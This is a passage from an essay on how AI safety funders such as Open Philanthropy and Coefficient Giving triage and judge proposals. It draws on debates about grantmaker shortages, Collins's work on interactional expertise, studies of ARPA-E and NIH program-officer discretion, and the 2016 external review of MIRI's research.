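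Mistaken rejections at triage are serious because no later stage can correct them. Suppose that 100 of the 500 proposals deserve a grant, and that triage selects 60 of those 100 for investigation. The funder then loses 40 good projects, even if every investigation reaches the right answer. It will rarely discover these mistakes, because unfunded projects usually leave no results to examine. A team might therefore make better decisions by spending two hours on triage per proposal instead of one, though with 500 proposals this would leave time for 25 fewer investigations.

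Hazell regularly saw proposals that were plausibly good enough to fund get rejected or wait too long, mostly because nobody was free to evaluate them properly. He found it especially hard to reject people for that reason. Applicants may never learn the reason, because Open Philanthropy planned to give no feedback on most expressions of interest in governance. A researcher rejected without explanation cannot tell whether the idea was bad or the officer was busy, and may drop a good project.

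A funder can also limit *N* by closing its calls. Open Philanthropy stopped taking ordinary applications to its technical call on 15 April 2025. For three more months it accepted revised proposals from people it had asked to resubmit, and held other late applicants to a high bar. It warned that replies would be slow because most staff had moved on to later stages. The governance call was supposed to stay open indefinitely, but Coefficient Giving closed it on 25 January 2026 so that staff could find and fill gaps themselves. Closing a call seems easier for a funder than managing a long queue, but it also shuts out an unknowable number of people who would have applied.

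Renewals are harder to assess from outside. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers acknowledge making some renewals very quickly, which is reasonable when they know the grantee well. According to the late-2025 notice, more staff would also let the team engage more with its largest grantees, including by suggesting changes to their research. This suggests that even the largest grants get less attention than the officers would like, but it does not show that anyone renews grants without examining them.

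### Why active grantmaking takes more hours per dollar

Passive grantmaking means assessing the proposals that arrive. Program officers can do more than accept or reject them. Hazell describes asking applicants to expand one part of a budget and cut another, or making the second half of a grant depend on milestones. But by then the applicant has already found a problem, devised a plan and assembled a team. *What's wrong with grantmaking* (2026) objects that this requires every applicant to be good at both choosing a project and running it, when someone who sees which project the field needs may be the wrong person to run it.

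In active grantmaking, the program officer develops a project before there is a proposal to investigate. Suppose an officer suspects that too few people study how fine-tuning weakens safety training. The officer has to read the existing research, ask specialists whether the gap is real, write a project description, look for someone to lead the project, and persuade that person to leave their job. The new group may later need help hiring staff and finding other donors. Many attempts presumably end partway, and the hours spent on them produce no grant.

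Program officers can shape proposals before they are submitted. Junior grantmakers whom MATS places with the technical team may draft a section of a future call for proposals, which usually takes a long literature review and conversations with many outside people. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, Mendel objected to the idea that his job was to sort a pile of applications. Hazell quotes him as saying that he spends most of his time attracting better proposals by writing calls, pitching research agendas to promising researchers and steering applicants towards more ambitious plans.

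In a hypothetical example, renewing a $10 million grant takes 20 hours, or 2 hours per million dollars. Creating an organisation that starts with $1 million might take 200 hours, a hundred times as many per dollar. If the new organisation grows and later receives a $10 million renewal that takes 20 hours, the average over both grants falls to 20 hours per million. The extra work is worthwhile only if enough of the new organisations survive and do something that existing ones would not have done.

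Coefficient Giving has made the same argument without numbers, calling new grantees "far more labor intensive per dollar moved at the beginning" but a source of more capacity later. Its best-known example is MATS, the training programme for alignment researchers, which received $250,000 in 2019, when it was a student side project. The first cohort had five fellows; cohorts now have about 100, and MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. The case shows that a small early grant can have a large effect, but it is weak evidence about the average new organisation, because the funder chose the example from among its successes and students had already started the programme before the grant.

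Active grantmaking also changes what an officer has to judge. A peer reviewer can check the method of a written proposal, but the officer must first decide that a subject is neglected and important. The Royal Society's committees failed at a similar task in 1945. Hazell thinks that even a week of shallow work on an unexplored area can turn up exciting opportunities. Finding them may be easier in a young field with few funders than it was in British chemistry. Coefficient Giving's chief executive is wary of funders who believe they have all the answers and treat grantees almost as subcontractors. Polanyi used his jigsaw puzzle analogy to make much the same complaint about putting a director in charge of science.

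### The 2026 dispute over the bottleneck

Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's AI governance team, argued in May 2026 that a shortage of grantmakers was holding back the whole field. Dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over several years, he wrote, but most of the money depended on a tiny number of people who could find and vet projects. He expected a new recruit to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. When Coefficient Giving hired one person fewer, those millions usually sat in an account for another year. Coefficient Giving was hiring more than ten people in that round, and had said in its announcement that it saw more promising opportunities than it could evaluate.

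These statements come from an employer trying to attract applicants, so they warrant some caution. But recruiting does seem to have been difficult, as Coefficient Giving extended the deadline by a week because too few people had applied.

The blogger Scott Alexander doubted that funders had to hire more staff before they could give away more money. He named five organisations that he thought could put an extra $10 million to good use immediately, including MATS and METR, which evaluates AI models. He said he had not thought the list through. He also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where he has sometimes worked as a temporary grantmaker. The fund's temporary grantmakers look into the field for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars to organisations that seem good and short of money. Alexander argued that either this works, which means grantmaking is easy and Coefficient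 Giving should be able to do it too, or grantmaking is hard, and the fund should stop because its quick decisions do harm.

Muehlhauser replied that an organisation could have a funding gap for several reasons, even when Coefficient Giving thought well of it:

- It may want to depend less on Coefficient Giving, and money from other funders is scarcer.
- It could do some good with more money, but less than Coefficient Giving requires of a grant.
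- It may have become able to spend more since its last grant, and officers cannot re-examine every grantee every few months.
- It may be waiting for an officer to have time for a renewal.

Alexander might also have missed a grant that Coefficient Giving had approved but not yet made public. Muehlhauser said his organisation already generously supported many of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recent grantees. He had specific information that made him doubt some of the fund's other grants, and he wondered whether grantmakers with more time would have made the same decisions. He said most of the new staff time, at least on his team, would go to strategy and active grantmaking. As far as he knew, nearly all of the fund's grants responded to applications.

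The first two reasons in this reply don't concern staffing, but the last two partly support Alexander. They mean that known organisations that Coefficient Giving thinks well of do sometimes wait for money because nobody has time to look at them again. Whether they should wait depends on how much another 20 hours would improve the decision. Neither man offered evidence on that, such as a comparison of how quick and slow grants turned out. There is also a third possibility besides Alexander's two, which is that quick grants to well-known organisations could do good on average while missing most of the projects that need a specialist or a founder.

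The events of summer 2026 fit this reading fairly well. Coefficient Giving distributed far more money by shortening its investigations and making larger grants, as Alexander's argument implied it could. Yet it still named staff time as the main limit on its impact, and expected to keep refusing many good proposals. A shortage of staff time seems to limit the range of work a large funder can assess and start much more than it limits how much money the funder can spend.

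Other participants questioned whether a shortage of grantmakers would mean more people should take the job. A reader of Hazell's post guessed that about 1,000 people worked full-time on AI safety, or about twenty for every grantmaker. Hazell thought the ratio was hard to interpret because grantmakers help decide how many people can do the work. In the May exchange, one of Muehlhauser's colleagues similarly suggested comparing grantmakers with the people who could work on AI safety if they had funding. A critic answered that this group might include almost everyone, and that when money is plentiful and people are scarce, some grantmakers might do more good by taking on projects themselves.

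Three years earlier, people in the field had described a shortage of money instead. For several years before 2023, grantmakers had reported more money than promising projects. But that summer, a new funding round called Lightspeed Grants had reportedly received far more promising applications than it could fund, and the Long-Term Future Fund, a source of small grants, could not afford everything it wanted to support. These reports were hearsay from conversations with grantmakers, but they need not conflict with what Coefficient Giving said later. Small funds can run out of money while the largest funder runs out of staff time, and applicants who need the small funds will still face a shortage of money. In autumn 2023, Open Philanthropy was recruiting for more than 20 roles on its catastrophic-risk teams, including technical safety (*New roles on my team*).

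The participants also disagreed about who could fill the jobs. In April Alexander had asked why charities could not hire some of the many bright young people who wanted to work for them. Hazell replied that such people did apply, but that relatively senior candidates were scarcer, those with perhaps six or more years of work experience who could manage others and set strategy. Funders were also slow to hand over authority. A manager can review a researcher's work before it is released, but a busy manager finds it harder to check a grantmaker's judgement, and a mistake has worse consequences. Hazell thought Coefficient Giving had probably hired too slowly in the past.

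Alexander took this to mean that grantmakers themselves needed about six years' experience, and complained that public appeals for staff drew applications from thousands of people whom nobody intended to hire. Muehlhauser did not fully agree with Hazell. He wrote that some specialist and senior posts did need years of experience, but that four people on his own team, including Hazell, had joined straight from university or around the time of graduate school and had moved large sums within 18 months. Another participant objected that all four had been to Harvard or Oxford, so their success was weak evidence about graduates in general. Muehlhauser conceded that a team can take only a limited number of beginners before it needs more managers, which leaves his position close to what Hazell had actually written.

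The technical team has hired people with different amounts of research experience. MacDermott has a doctorate in computer science and worked as a research scientist, while Ewart came from an undergraduate degree and a research fellowship at Anthropic. The team advertised its most junior grantmaking post for people with roughly six months to two years of relevant experience, and described published safety research as useful but not essential at any level. By the formula above, either kind of recruit adds about 1,070 hours a year. The formula counts all hours equally, but they are not equally useful for judging the mathematician's proof sketch. An officer who has never studied learning theory may settle less in twenty hours than someone who has studied it would in one.

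## How program officers judge research they do not do

Suppose the two postdocs with the probe for false answers get past triage, and a program officer has twenty hours to evaluate them. Reading the proposal takes only a few. The officer may notice that the plan covers a single model, and that the probe could be reacting to odd wording rather than to a conflict with information the model has learned. The officer raises both points on the video call and listens to the replies. Applicants who know their subject will often have already thought of an objection and can describe a control experiment to address it. The officer then asks former supervisors and co-authors for references, above all about whether the pair finish what they start.

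Next the officer tries to improve the proposal. Hazell mentions changing the budget or length of the grant, criticising the applicants' strategy, suggesting a role they had not considered and pushing them to be more ambitious. The postdocs might end up with a second model, a part-time engineer and $260,000 instead of the $200,000 they asked for.

Finally, the officer writes a recommendation and argues for it to someone who knows less about the subject. Hazell considers this a big part of the job, because a grant that seems obvious to an officer who has spent months in one area may not seem so to a chief executive with many other duties. Coefficient Giving wants its grantmakers to argue concisely, avoid buzzwords and be open about their reasoning. A senior reader can check that the argument holds together but probably won't check whether the control experiment is the right one, so the officer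 may be the last person in the organisation to judge that.

Coefficient Giving looks for people for its technical team who can assess a proposal's feasibility, novelty and potential contribution to its area, and who are comfortable in technical conversations with researchers. It does not require candidates to have published research, but it expects to rely significantly on its grantmakers' inside views about individual grants, and "often about entire research agendas". An inside view is a judgement based on the arguments and evidence rather than on other people's opinions or credentials.

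For Coefficient Giving, relevant experience includes anything that involves spending much of one's time thinking, talking or reading about technical AI safety, so a candidate could qualify without ever having run an experiment. Polanyi believed that people learn research through apprenticeship, and he would have asked what such a candidate had learned by talking about it.

### Learning a science by talking

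The sociologist Harry Collins began interviewing physicists who were looking for gravitational waves in 1972. In *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016), he recalls that from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he spent more time with them than with other sociologists. He couldn't do a calculation, help build a detector or contribute to a paper, but he found that he could talk physics with them fairly well over lunch. He named this interactional expertise, the mastery of a field's language and reasoning without the ability to do its research. Someone who can do the research has contributory expertise.

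Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, explain the idea by separating language from practice. A community needs both, since nobody could talk about tennis as players do if nobody played it, but an individual can learn to understand the practice from the talk alone. The strongest form of their hypothesis is that a person with only interactional expertise can in principle do as well as a practitioner in any test that uses words alone. They say this conjecture may be wrong, and they already think it needs changing for people with certain conditions that affect early brain development.

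Collins and Evans agree with Polanyi that much scientific knowledge is tacit, but they think people can acquire it through conversation. They call the result interactional expertise, and argue that reviewers could not assess grant applications without it. In *Virtual diversity* (2024), Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo argue that this expertise is enough for people to make sound technical judgements. They point to managers of technical projects, who contribute to a field without being able to carry out its procedures. This is the best theoretical argument that a program officer who has never done alignment research can judge it.

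Collins showed this skill in a 2000 argument with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a $100 million project to build gravitational-wave detectors with four-kilometre arms. Barish held that a prototype with 40-metre arms had already reduced the noise to about the required level, and that the longer arms would supply the rest of the sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which the large detectors needed in order to have enough light, and it had not. He then asked whether the new configuration could introduce new noise. Barish agreed that it could, though he expected only tedious engineering problems and no fundamental obstacle.

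Program officers need to ask questions like these. If the postdocs test their probe on a small model and promise that it will work on a large one, the officer has to find out what else changes with size. But Collins had taken his argument from Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist, so he showed only that he could understand an expert's objection and press it in a live argument, not that he could find one himself. When he later tried to work out some principles of data analysis on his own, he ended up in another heated dispute with the physicists. Collins and Evans call that attempt futile and perhaps misguided.

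### The imitation test

Collins then tested whether physicists could tell him from one of their own. A gravitational-wave physicist emailed seven technical questions to Collins and to another physicist in the field. Nine more gravitational-wave physicists received both sets of answers and had to say which were Collins's. Seven could not decide, and two took Collins for the physicist. *Faking it for physicists* (2006), a news report from the time, follows Collins in presenting the result as proof that outsiders such as peer reviewers can acquire this kind of expertise.

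The test's rules favoured him. The questioner could not ask for mathematics or algebra, the organisers edited the answers to remove signs of personal style, and the judges had to concentrate on substance. These rules make sense for testing whether someone understands a field's ideas. But they leave out most of what an officer would need to judge the mathematician's proposal, because someone could pass the test and still miss a gap in a proof sketch.

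The test Collins passed was also a test of existing knowledge. The physicist who set the questions could presumably recognise a good answer, but nobody knows yet what a proposed experiment will find. To learn whether Collins could judge proposals, someone would have had to ask him to rank some and compare his ranking with the results years later. He also passed after nearly a decade of deep immersion in one field, while Open Philanthropy's 2025 call alone covered 21 research areas.

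Other versions of the game suggest that Collins was not an exception. Blind people who pretend to be sighted do much better than sighted people who pretend to be blind, presumably because the blind spend their lives among people who talk about seeing. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006) reports that people who had learned a group's language well could not be told apart from its full members by their words alone. These experiments support the general idea, but blind people have had a lifetime of conversation with the sighted, which is more practice than even Collins had.

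A repeat in 2015 is closer to a program officer's work, because people also had to mark one another's answers. Collins answered eight new questions, as did three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers or astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his research. Markers gave each answer 1 to 4 points, for a maximum total of 32. Two physicists from another university, who worked on optics and particle physics, later marked the answers. The table gives the average total for each group.

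| Who marked | Gravitational-wave physicists | Astronomers | Social scientists | Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 | 17 | 25 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's research | 27 | 23 | 20 | 27 |
| Two other social scientists | 19 | 17 | 19 | 20 |
| Collins | 23 | 13 | 11 | 28 |
| One physicist from another university | 25 | 18 | 18 | 19 |
| The other physicist | 19 | 18 | 19 | 17 |

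The gravitational-wave physicists scored Collins close to themselves and far above the astronomers, who did little better than the social scientists. This is a problem for Polanyi's idea of overlapping neighbourhoods, because the astronomers worked down the corridor, and the best of them had attended seminars on the subject and read papers on it for peer-review committees. The astronomers may still have been able to recognise good answers that they could not have given, but nobody asked them to mark any. The two physicists from elsewhere did mark the answers, and only one of them gave the specialists clearly higher scores than everyone else. The social scientists who knew Collins's research were better than the other physicist at telling the specialists from everyone else. But the groups had only one to four people, so a difference of two or three points could easily be chance.

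Critics have doubted how widely the idea of interactional expertise applies. A review in American Scientist of Collins and Evans's book argues that their account works when one specialty is clearly relevant, but less well when many specialties compete, as they usually do for alignment funders. *On interactional expertise* objects that Collins weakens a useful concept by treating activists, critics, journalists and some science administrators as equivalent.

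Collins and Evans share some of this worry. They warn against a "lite" version of the idea, in which people claim interactional expertise without independent grounds. They suggest that anyone claiming this expertise ask themselves whether they could pass an imitation test on the technical substance of the field and, if not, which questions they would fail. An officer who used to do interpretability research might pass a test on the postdocs' probe, struggle with some questions about the economists' contracts, and fail most questions about the mathematician's proof.

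### Choosing between two advisers

A program officer who isn't competent to judge a proposal has to consult people who are, and those people may disagree. Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* how a novice can justifiably choose between two experts without using any opinion of their own on the subject. He compares the novice to a juror who did not see the crime but can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight.

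Goldman considers five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

- the arguments that each expert gives, including replies to the other
- the agreement of further experts with one side
- assessments of the two experts by people who know the field, including their formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* recommends that policymakers use a very similar list. It describes the skill as social, because people who cannot assess a claim themselves have to decide whom to believe.

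Suppose two invented learning theorists, Ruth and Daniel, advise on the mathematician's proposal. Both expect the mathematician to prove a bound of the form

*p*ₜ ≤ *p*₀ + *ct*,

where *p*ₜ is again the probability of a broken safety rule after *t* steps of fine-tuning, and *c* is the most that this probability can rise in one step. They disagree about *c*. If *p*₀ is 1%, the bound rules nothing out once *t* reaches 0.99/*c*. Ruth expects *c* to be about 0.0001, which would keep the bound informative for almost 9,900 steps. Daniel expects about 0.1, which would make it useless within ten. The officer has no idea who is right.

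Ruth argues that new data similar to the original safety data can change the model's behaviour only slightly at each step. Daniel replies that similarity limits the average change, while the theorem has to cover the worst case. The officer can't fully assess this reply but can ask Ruth to answer it. If she avoids the point twice, that is some evidence against her. A quick and confident answer is weaker evidence in her favour, because it may only show that she debates well.

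Four other theorists side with Ruth, and three of them are her former students. Goldman argues that people who would repeat someone's opinion whether or not it was true add no evidence for it. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting the experts on each side is often a bad idea but denies that Goldman's principle holds in general. If a student chose to follow Ruth because she is usually right, for instance, the student's agreement is some evidence for her view, though weaker evidence than a separate calculation would be.

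Credentials and interests don't help the officer much here. Ruth holds a chair and Daniel finished his doctorate two years ago, but both clearly know learning theory, and the officer can't infer the size of a constant in an unproved theorem from their credentials. Both also have a stake in the decision, since Ruth would use the result in her own work and Daniel has a rival approach that also needs funding.

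Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. For example, a novice who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still check an astronomer's prediction by looking at the sky that day. The officer could ask Ruth and Daniel for earlier estimates of such constants and compare them with what people later proved. There may be too few estimates to compare, though, and claims about future AI systems can't yet be checked this way.

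The officer might now lean slightly towards Daniel. But the officer also knows that the whole dispute is about one number, and can offer the mathematician three months' salary to estimate *c* for a small network before deciding whether to fund the rest of the year. The result may not hold for a large network, so the officer should ask both advisers beforehand what result would change their minds.

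Collins describes a real case in which insiders could judge the evidence more easily. Joseph Weber, who had claimed for years to have detected gravitational waves with metal bars, wrote to his representatives in Congress in 1992. He said his new theory of the bars' sensitivity meant that detectors such as LIGO's were a waste of money. Mainstream physicists had no trouble rejecting this, but a politician could not have refuted it. Collins concludes that decision-makers outside a field must rely on the opinion of its mainstream institutions. That helps with Weber, who was almost alone in his view, but not with Ruth and Daniel, because both belong to the mainstream.

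### When staff can overrule reviewers

Program staff once had more freedom than most public agencies now give them. American peer review of proposals goes back to the Office of Naval Research in the 1940s, where a manager who was unsure of a proposal would mail a copy to a colleague and then telephone. Political pressure later moved much of the power from staff to reviewers. Goldstein and Kearney (2024) recount this history in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, then discuss an agency that returned the power to its staff.

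ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for high-risk energy research, hires technical experts as program directors for three years at a time. Each director designs a program around a technical target. One program, for electric-car batteries, spent $35 million on ten research teams. Outside reviewers score every full proposal from 1 to 5 on its impact, scientific merit, team and management plan. Applicants may reply to the reviewers' comments. The program director then recommends which proposals to fund. The agency's head makes the formal decision but almost always follows the recommendation.

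ARPA-E's program directors may ignore reviewers' scores, so Goldstein and Kearney could compare the projects the agency chose with those it would have chosen by score alone. They used all full proposals up to the end of 2015, apart from a few programmes with a different format, and also interviewed program directors. About half of the funded projects had been "promoted", meaning that a director chose them despite low scores. Directors were more likely to choose a proposal when its reviewers disagreed, especially if at least one was enthusiastic. For example, a proposal with scores of 4, 4, 3 and 3 would tie in a simple ranking with one scoring 5, 5, 2 and 2, but a typical director would tend to prefer the second. Directors also seemed to favour proposals that reviewers called creative.

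On average, the promoted projects did as well as the others on short-term measures, including publications, patents and market engagement. If the scores were a good guide and the directors had chosen on a whim, the promoted projects should have done worse. So the directors may have known something the scores didn't reflect. But the scores may also have been a poor guide, in which case almost any choice would have done as well. Short-term measures may also miss the rare large success that ARPA-E exists to find.

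The comparison has other weaknesses. Nobody can observe how the rejected high-scoring projects would have turned out. Program directors also manage the projects they select, and may have given extra help to those they had taken a risk in choosing. In some cases where a director appears to have overruled a reviewer, the reviewer's objection may have been convincingly answered after the scores were in. Kearney and Goldstein disclose that Kearney works with an investment firm that supports some of the companies ARPA-E funded.

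Evidence from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is less favourable to staff. *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding* (Ginther and Heggeness, 2020) examined a prestigious NIH postdoctoral fellowship for which staff could depart from the order of reviewers' scores. It found that the scores predicted later success as an independent researcher better than staff discretion did. Fellowships depend more on the person than on the project, so the result may not apply to proposals for a theorem or a probe. Success in a research career also depends partly on other reviewers' opinions, which gives the original reviewers an advantage in predicting it.

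The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. ARPA-E hired specialists to take risks within a program they had designed, and measured its projects over a few years. The NIH staff were choosing young scientists. Coefficient Giving's officers resemble the ARPA-E directors in their freedom and their willingness to back unusual work, but the ARPA-E directors had a full set of outside reviews when they disagreed with the reviewers. The ARPA-E study is evidence for giving officers discretion when they have such reviews, and much weaker evidence for giving it to an officer who has only the proposal, a call and some references. Good Science Project's *High-Risk, High-Reward Research* suggests that agencies test discretion by letting program officers bypass the ratings for projects they think highly valuable.

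### Where an officer's judgement fails

An officer's knowledge starts to age as soon as they leave research. When Collins marked the answers in 2015, he gave the physicists 23 points and himself 28. One question was why a future detector would be underground. Collins had learned that wind-driven changes in air density would disturb the mirrors through gravity, and he thought the physicists had all got it wrong. His answer had been correct ten years earlier, but physicists had since found that effect to be small and worried more about tiny ripples in the ground. He had been as sure of this answer as of any other, and he discovered his mistake only after many inquiries. An officer who left interpretability three years ago may likewise reject the postdocs' probe for a reason that has since become outdated.

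Collins thinks he could repair such technical gaps with a few emails, but that rebuilding his knowledge of who is reliable would take years. In 1996 Weber published a paper that looked to an outsider as if it might deserve a Nobel Prize. Collins asked around and found that nobody else had read it, because Weber's credibility had fallen so low. Nobody could have learned this from the paper. After the first detection in 2015, Collins saved emails from 45 people over two days and roughly knew 20 of them. A few years earlier he would have known about 40. Much of an officer's skill in reading references must depend on this kind of knowledge, which can go out of date because people enter alignment research quickly. ARPA-E limits the problem by replacing its directors every few years. Coefficient Giving advertised its posts as permanent, and asks its grantmakers to keep up with new research and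 build relationships with leading researchers.

Officers also present other people's opinions as their own, often without meaning to. Hazell warns that grantmakers have broad mandates, rarely go as deep as they would like and "have to defer a decent amount". That is a sensible way to work, but it fits badly with an employer that wants inside views. Suppose an adviser is right about 80% of proposals, and an officer who works independently is right about 70%. If good and bad proposals are equally common and the two make unrelated mistakes, a proposal that both favour is good with probability

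(0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.90.

If the officer has adopted the adviser's opinion, the figure is still 0.80. A senior manager who reads that both support the grant may assume they judged it independently and believe a higher figure. The officer could prevent this by writing down which conclusions they reached themselves and which they took from someone else.

When a program officer explains their priorities and helps applicants revise their ideas, the applicants learn what the officer likes and pick up the officer's language, much as Collins picked up the physicists'. The economists might describe a result as relevant to sabotage by AI systems because they have heard that this worries the officer, even though the mathematics has hardly changed. Although Hazell had to watch for people trying to mislead him, he found nearly everyone he dealt with fairly honest and well-intentioned.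 But honest applicants can also adapt to their reader, and an officer who has spent hours reshaping a plan may no longer judge it as a stranger would.

Relying on one person's taste is riskier when the budget is larger. Goldstein and Kearney found signs that ARPA-E's directors differed from one another in idiosyncratic ways, so a proposal's chances may have depended on who held the job that year. Coefficient Giving tells candidates that grantmakers influence dozens of projects at once and set incentives for the whole field, and that a senior officer may manage a significant share of the team's budget. If that officer finds learning theory dull, researchers who need money will propose something else. Within a few years, not many people will be working on bounds like the mathematician's, and the next officer may take the lack of work as a sign that the subject has little to offer.

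## Technical advisers and the review of MIRI's research

Technical advisers are mainly useful because they let a program officer who has left research consult people who haven't. An adviser who still runs experiments or proves theorems knows which objections are out of date, and usually has a view on which lines of work would reduce risks from AI. Advisers also know other researchers, so when a proposal lies outside everyone's field, they can suggest a reviewer and later tell the officer how much to trust that person.

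Funders seldom publish what their advisers tell them, but Open Philanthropy did so in 2016 when it reviewed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and for several years mostly wrote and spoke about the dangers of advanced AI. In 2013 it changed its name and turned to a highly theoretical research agenda called Agent Foundations. Open Philanthropy explained its decision at length because other donors also found MIRI hard to assess. MIRI worked outside universities, on problems that often didn't belong to any single academic subfield.

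### What logical uncertainty is

In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), one of the external reviewers illustrated logical uncertainty with the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π. Nobody knows this digit, so it seems reasonable to give each of the ten possibilities a probability of 1/10. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because the digit follows from the definition of π, and the statement that it is 7 must therefore have a probability of exactly 1 or exactly 0. That rule suits a reasoner with unlimited time to calculate. Logical uncertainty is the problem of how a reasoner with limited time should assign probabilities to such statements, while making the probabilities of the ten digits add up to 1.

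MIRI cared about the problem because an advanced AI system would have to reason about computations too long to carry out, including those of its own program. MIRI argued that researchers won't properly understand how the system thinks if they have no theory of such reasoning.

In one of MIRI's papers, a program *M* takes a number *n* and a mathematical statement *φ*, and returns a probability *M*(*n*, *φ*) that approaches a limit as *n* grows. A reviewer objected that the running time grows doubly exponentially with *n*. If it were 2 to the power 2ⁿ, then *n* = 5 would take about four billion steps and *n* = 10 about 10³⁰⁸, more than any computer could perform. The reviewer also doubted that anyone could tell how close the probability for a small *n* was to the limit. MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, replied that he was not looking for a practical algorithm. He considered a slow program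 progress because the existing ideal theories of induction cannot be computed at all.

A reviewer of this work needs to know mathematical logic, probability theory and the theory of computation to check the proofs. Judging whether the results would make AI safer requires a different kind of knowledge, and in 2016 very few people had both.

### How Open Philanthropy designed the review

MIRI sent five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Four were about logical uncertainty. The fifth, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about self-reference. They had in mind software that replaces itself with a new version only after checking a proof that the new version is acceptable. The new version must then be able to check its own successor. Gödel's theorems seem to rule this out, because a very general logical system cannot prove its own consistency.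 Fallenstein and Kumar avoided this problem in HOL, a logic that computers can use to check proofs, by building a tower of levels in which trusting one level's proofs requires a slightly stronger assumption than that level uses.

Open Philanthropy asked for work by newer staff because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute. It also wanted to avoid older work that MIRI might have done with Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's four advisers. The other three were Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of the four advisers reviewed each of the four written papers.

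Seven computer science professors and one graduate student acted as external reviewers. Two of them reviewed each written paper, except the one on HOL, which had only one reviewer because Open Philanthropy had particular trouble finding anyone for it. That makes seven reviews from eight people, and the write-up doesn't account for the eighth. The fifth result, logical induction, had not yet been written up as a paper, and MIRI asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. MIRI presented it in person to Christiano and to the program officer Daniel Dewey, who each wrote a review.

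The external reviewers were to judge the scientific merit of MIRI's results, while the advisers were mainly to judge their relevance. In an email that Soares (2016) reprints in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Nick Beckstead, the program officer who led the investigation, explained that the external reviewers would judge whether the arguments were reasonable, how new the results were, how hard they were to get, and how much they added to the understanding of reasoning. The advisers would judge how far the results advanced MIRI's own agenda and whether more results like them would help with AI risk.

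Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and talked many times with MIRI's staff. Finally, he, Beckstead, the executive director Holden Karnofsky and the advisers met for a day to compare impressions.

Reviewing MIRI's research took a lot of time. The advisers wrote nine reviews and the outsiders seven. If each review took ten hours, which is a guess, they took 160 hours in total. An eight-hour meeting of seven people adds 56 hours and Dewey's study adds 100, so the total is more than 300 hours, not counting Beckstead's own time. A team could do about fifteen ordinary 20-hour investigations in that time. MIRI's senior staff also gave so much time that Open Philanthropy listed their time among its reasons for making a grant.

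### What the reviewers found

Before the reviews, Beckstead asked Soares to predict them. Soares gave rough odds that the external reviewers would call each paper bad, "meh" or good.

| Paper | Soares's odds (bad / meh / good) | What the reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL | 25% / 65% / 10% | Impressive |
| Optimal Predictors | 40% / 35% / 25% | Very mixed |
| Inductive Coherence | 20% / 60% / 20% | Apparently correct, but not very interesting |
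| Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning | 35% / 57% / 8% | Adds little, with gaps in the proofs |

Open Philanthropy called the MIRI research it reviewed, apart from the HOL paper, "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". After talking to its advisers, it compared everything it had reviewed to what an "intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would have done substantially more in that time.

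The advisers generally doubted that solving the problems on MIRI's agenda would be crucial. Some thought solutions could be beneficial but hard to reach. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's large models, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on an agenda with limited potential, but called its conclusion about potential "particularly tentative".

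Reviewers' verdicts on merit and relevance diverged most clearly on the HOL paper. The external reviewer called the results an important milestone and guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. Both advisers whose reviews of the paper appear in the published collection said they were not well qualified to judge its technical quality, but they doubted that the problem it addressed would matter for practical AI systems. One rated the paper about as promising as other safety research, and the other less promising than usual.

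The two external reviewers of the paper on online learning disagreed about basic facts. One thought a postdoc with the right background could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks, though a correct write-up would take a month or two. The other thought any competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. The first listed nine earlier works on learning from delayed information and pointed out that a 2013 paper already allowed for unlimited delays. The second knew of no other work on unlimited delays. Both thought the paper added little, so their disagreement hardly affected the overall verdict. But if Open Philanthropy had asked only one of them, its idea of how difficult the work was would have depended heavily on which one it asked.

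### MIRI's prediction and its reply

MIRI had predicted that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for, and that this would probably be so whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that is right, an unfavourable review is almost worthless as evidence. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 50% chance that MIRI has made real progress. If reviewers would be unimpressed 80% of the time when there is progress and 90% of the time when there is none, their verdict lowers the chance to

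0.8 / (0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 47%.

But if reviewers would be unimpressed only 40% of the time when there is real progress, the same verdict lowers the probability of real progress to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.9), or about 31%. These figures are invented, but they show that the two sides had to disagree about how often an outsider recognises good work of this kind.

The review of the HOL paper is evidence against MIRI's prediction. Soares gave the paper a 10% chance of a good external review and expected most reviewers not to understand it, but the external reviewer found it exceptionally well written and understood its point without help from MIRI. This suggests that the right specialist could recognise good work by MIRI, so the cool response to the other papers is probably some evidence about their quality. Soares also said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the online learning result incorrect, but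 one reviewer found problems in the proofs serious enough that the result could not be relied on as written. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI published clarifications.

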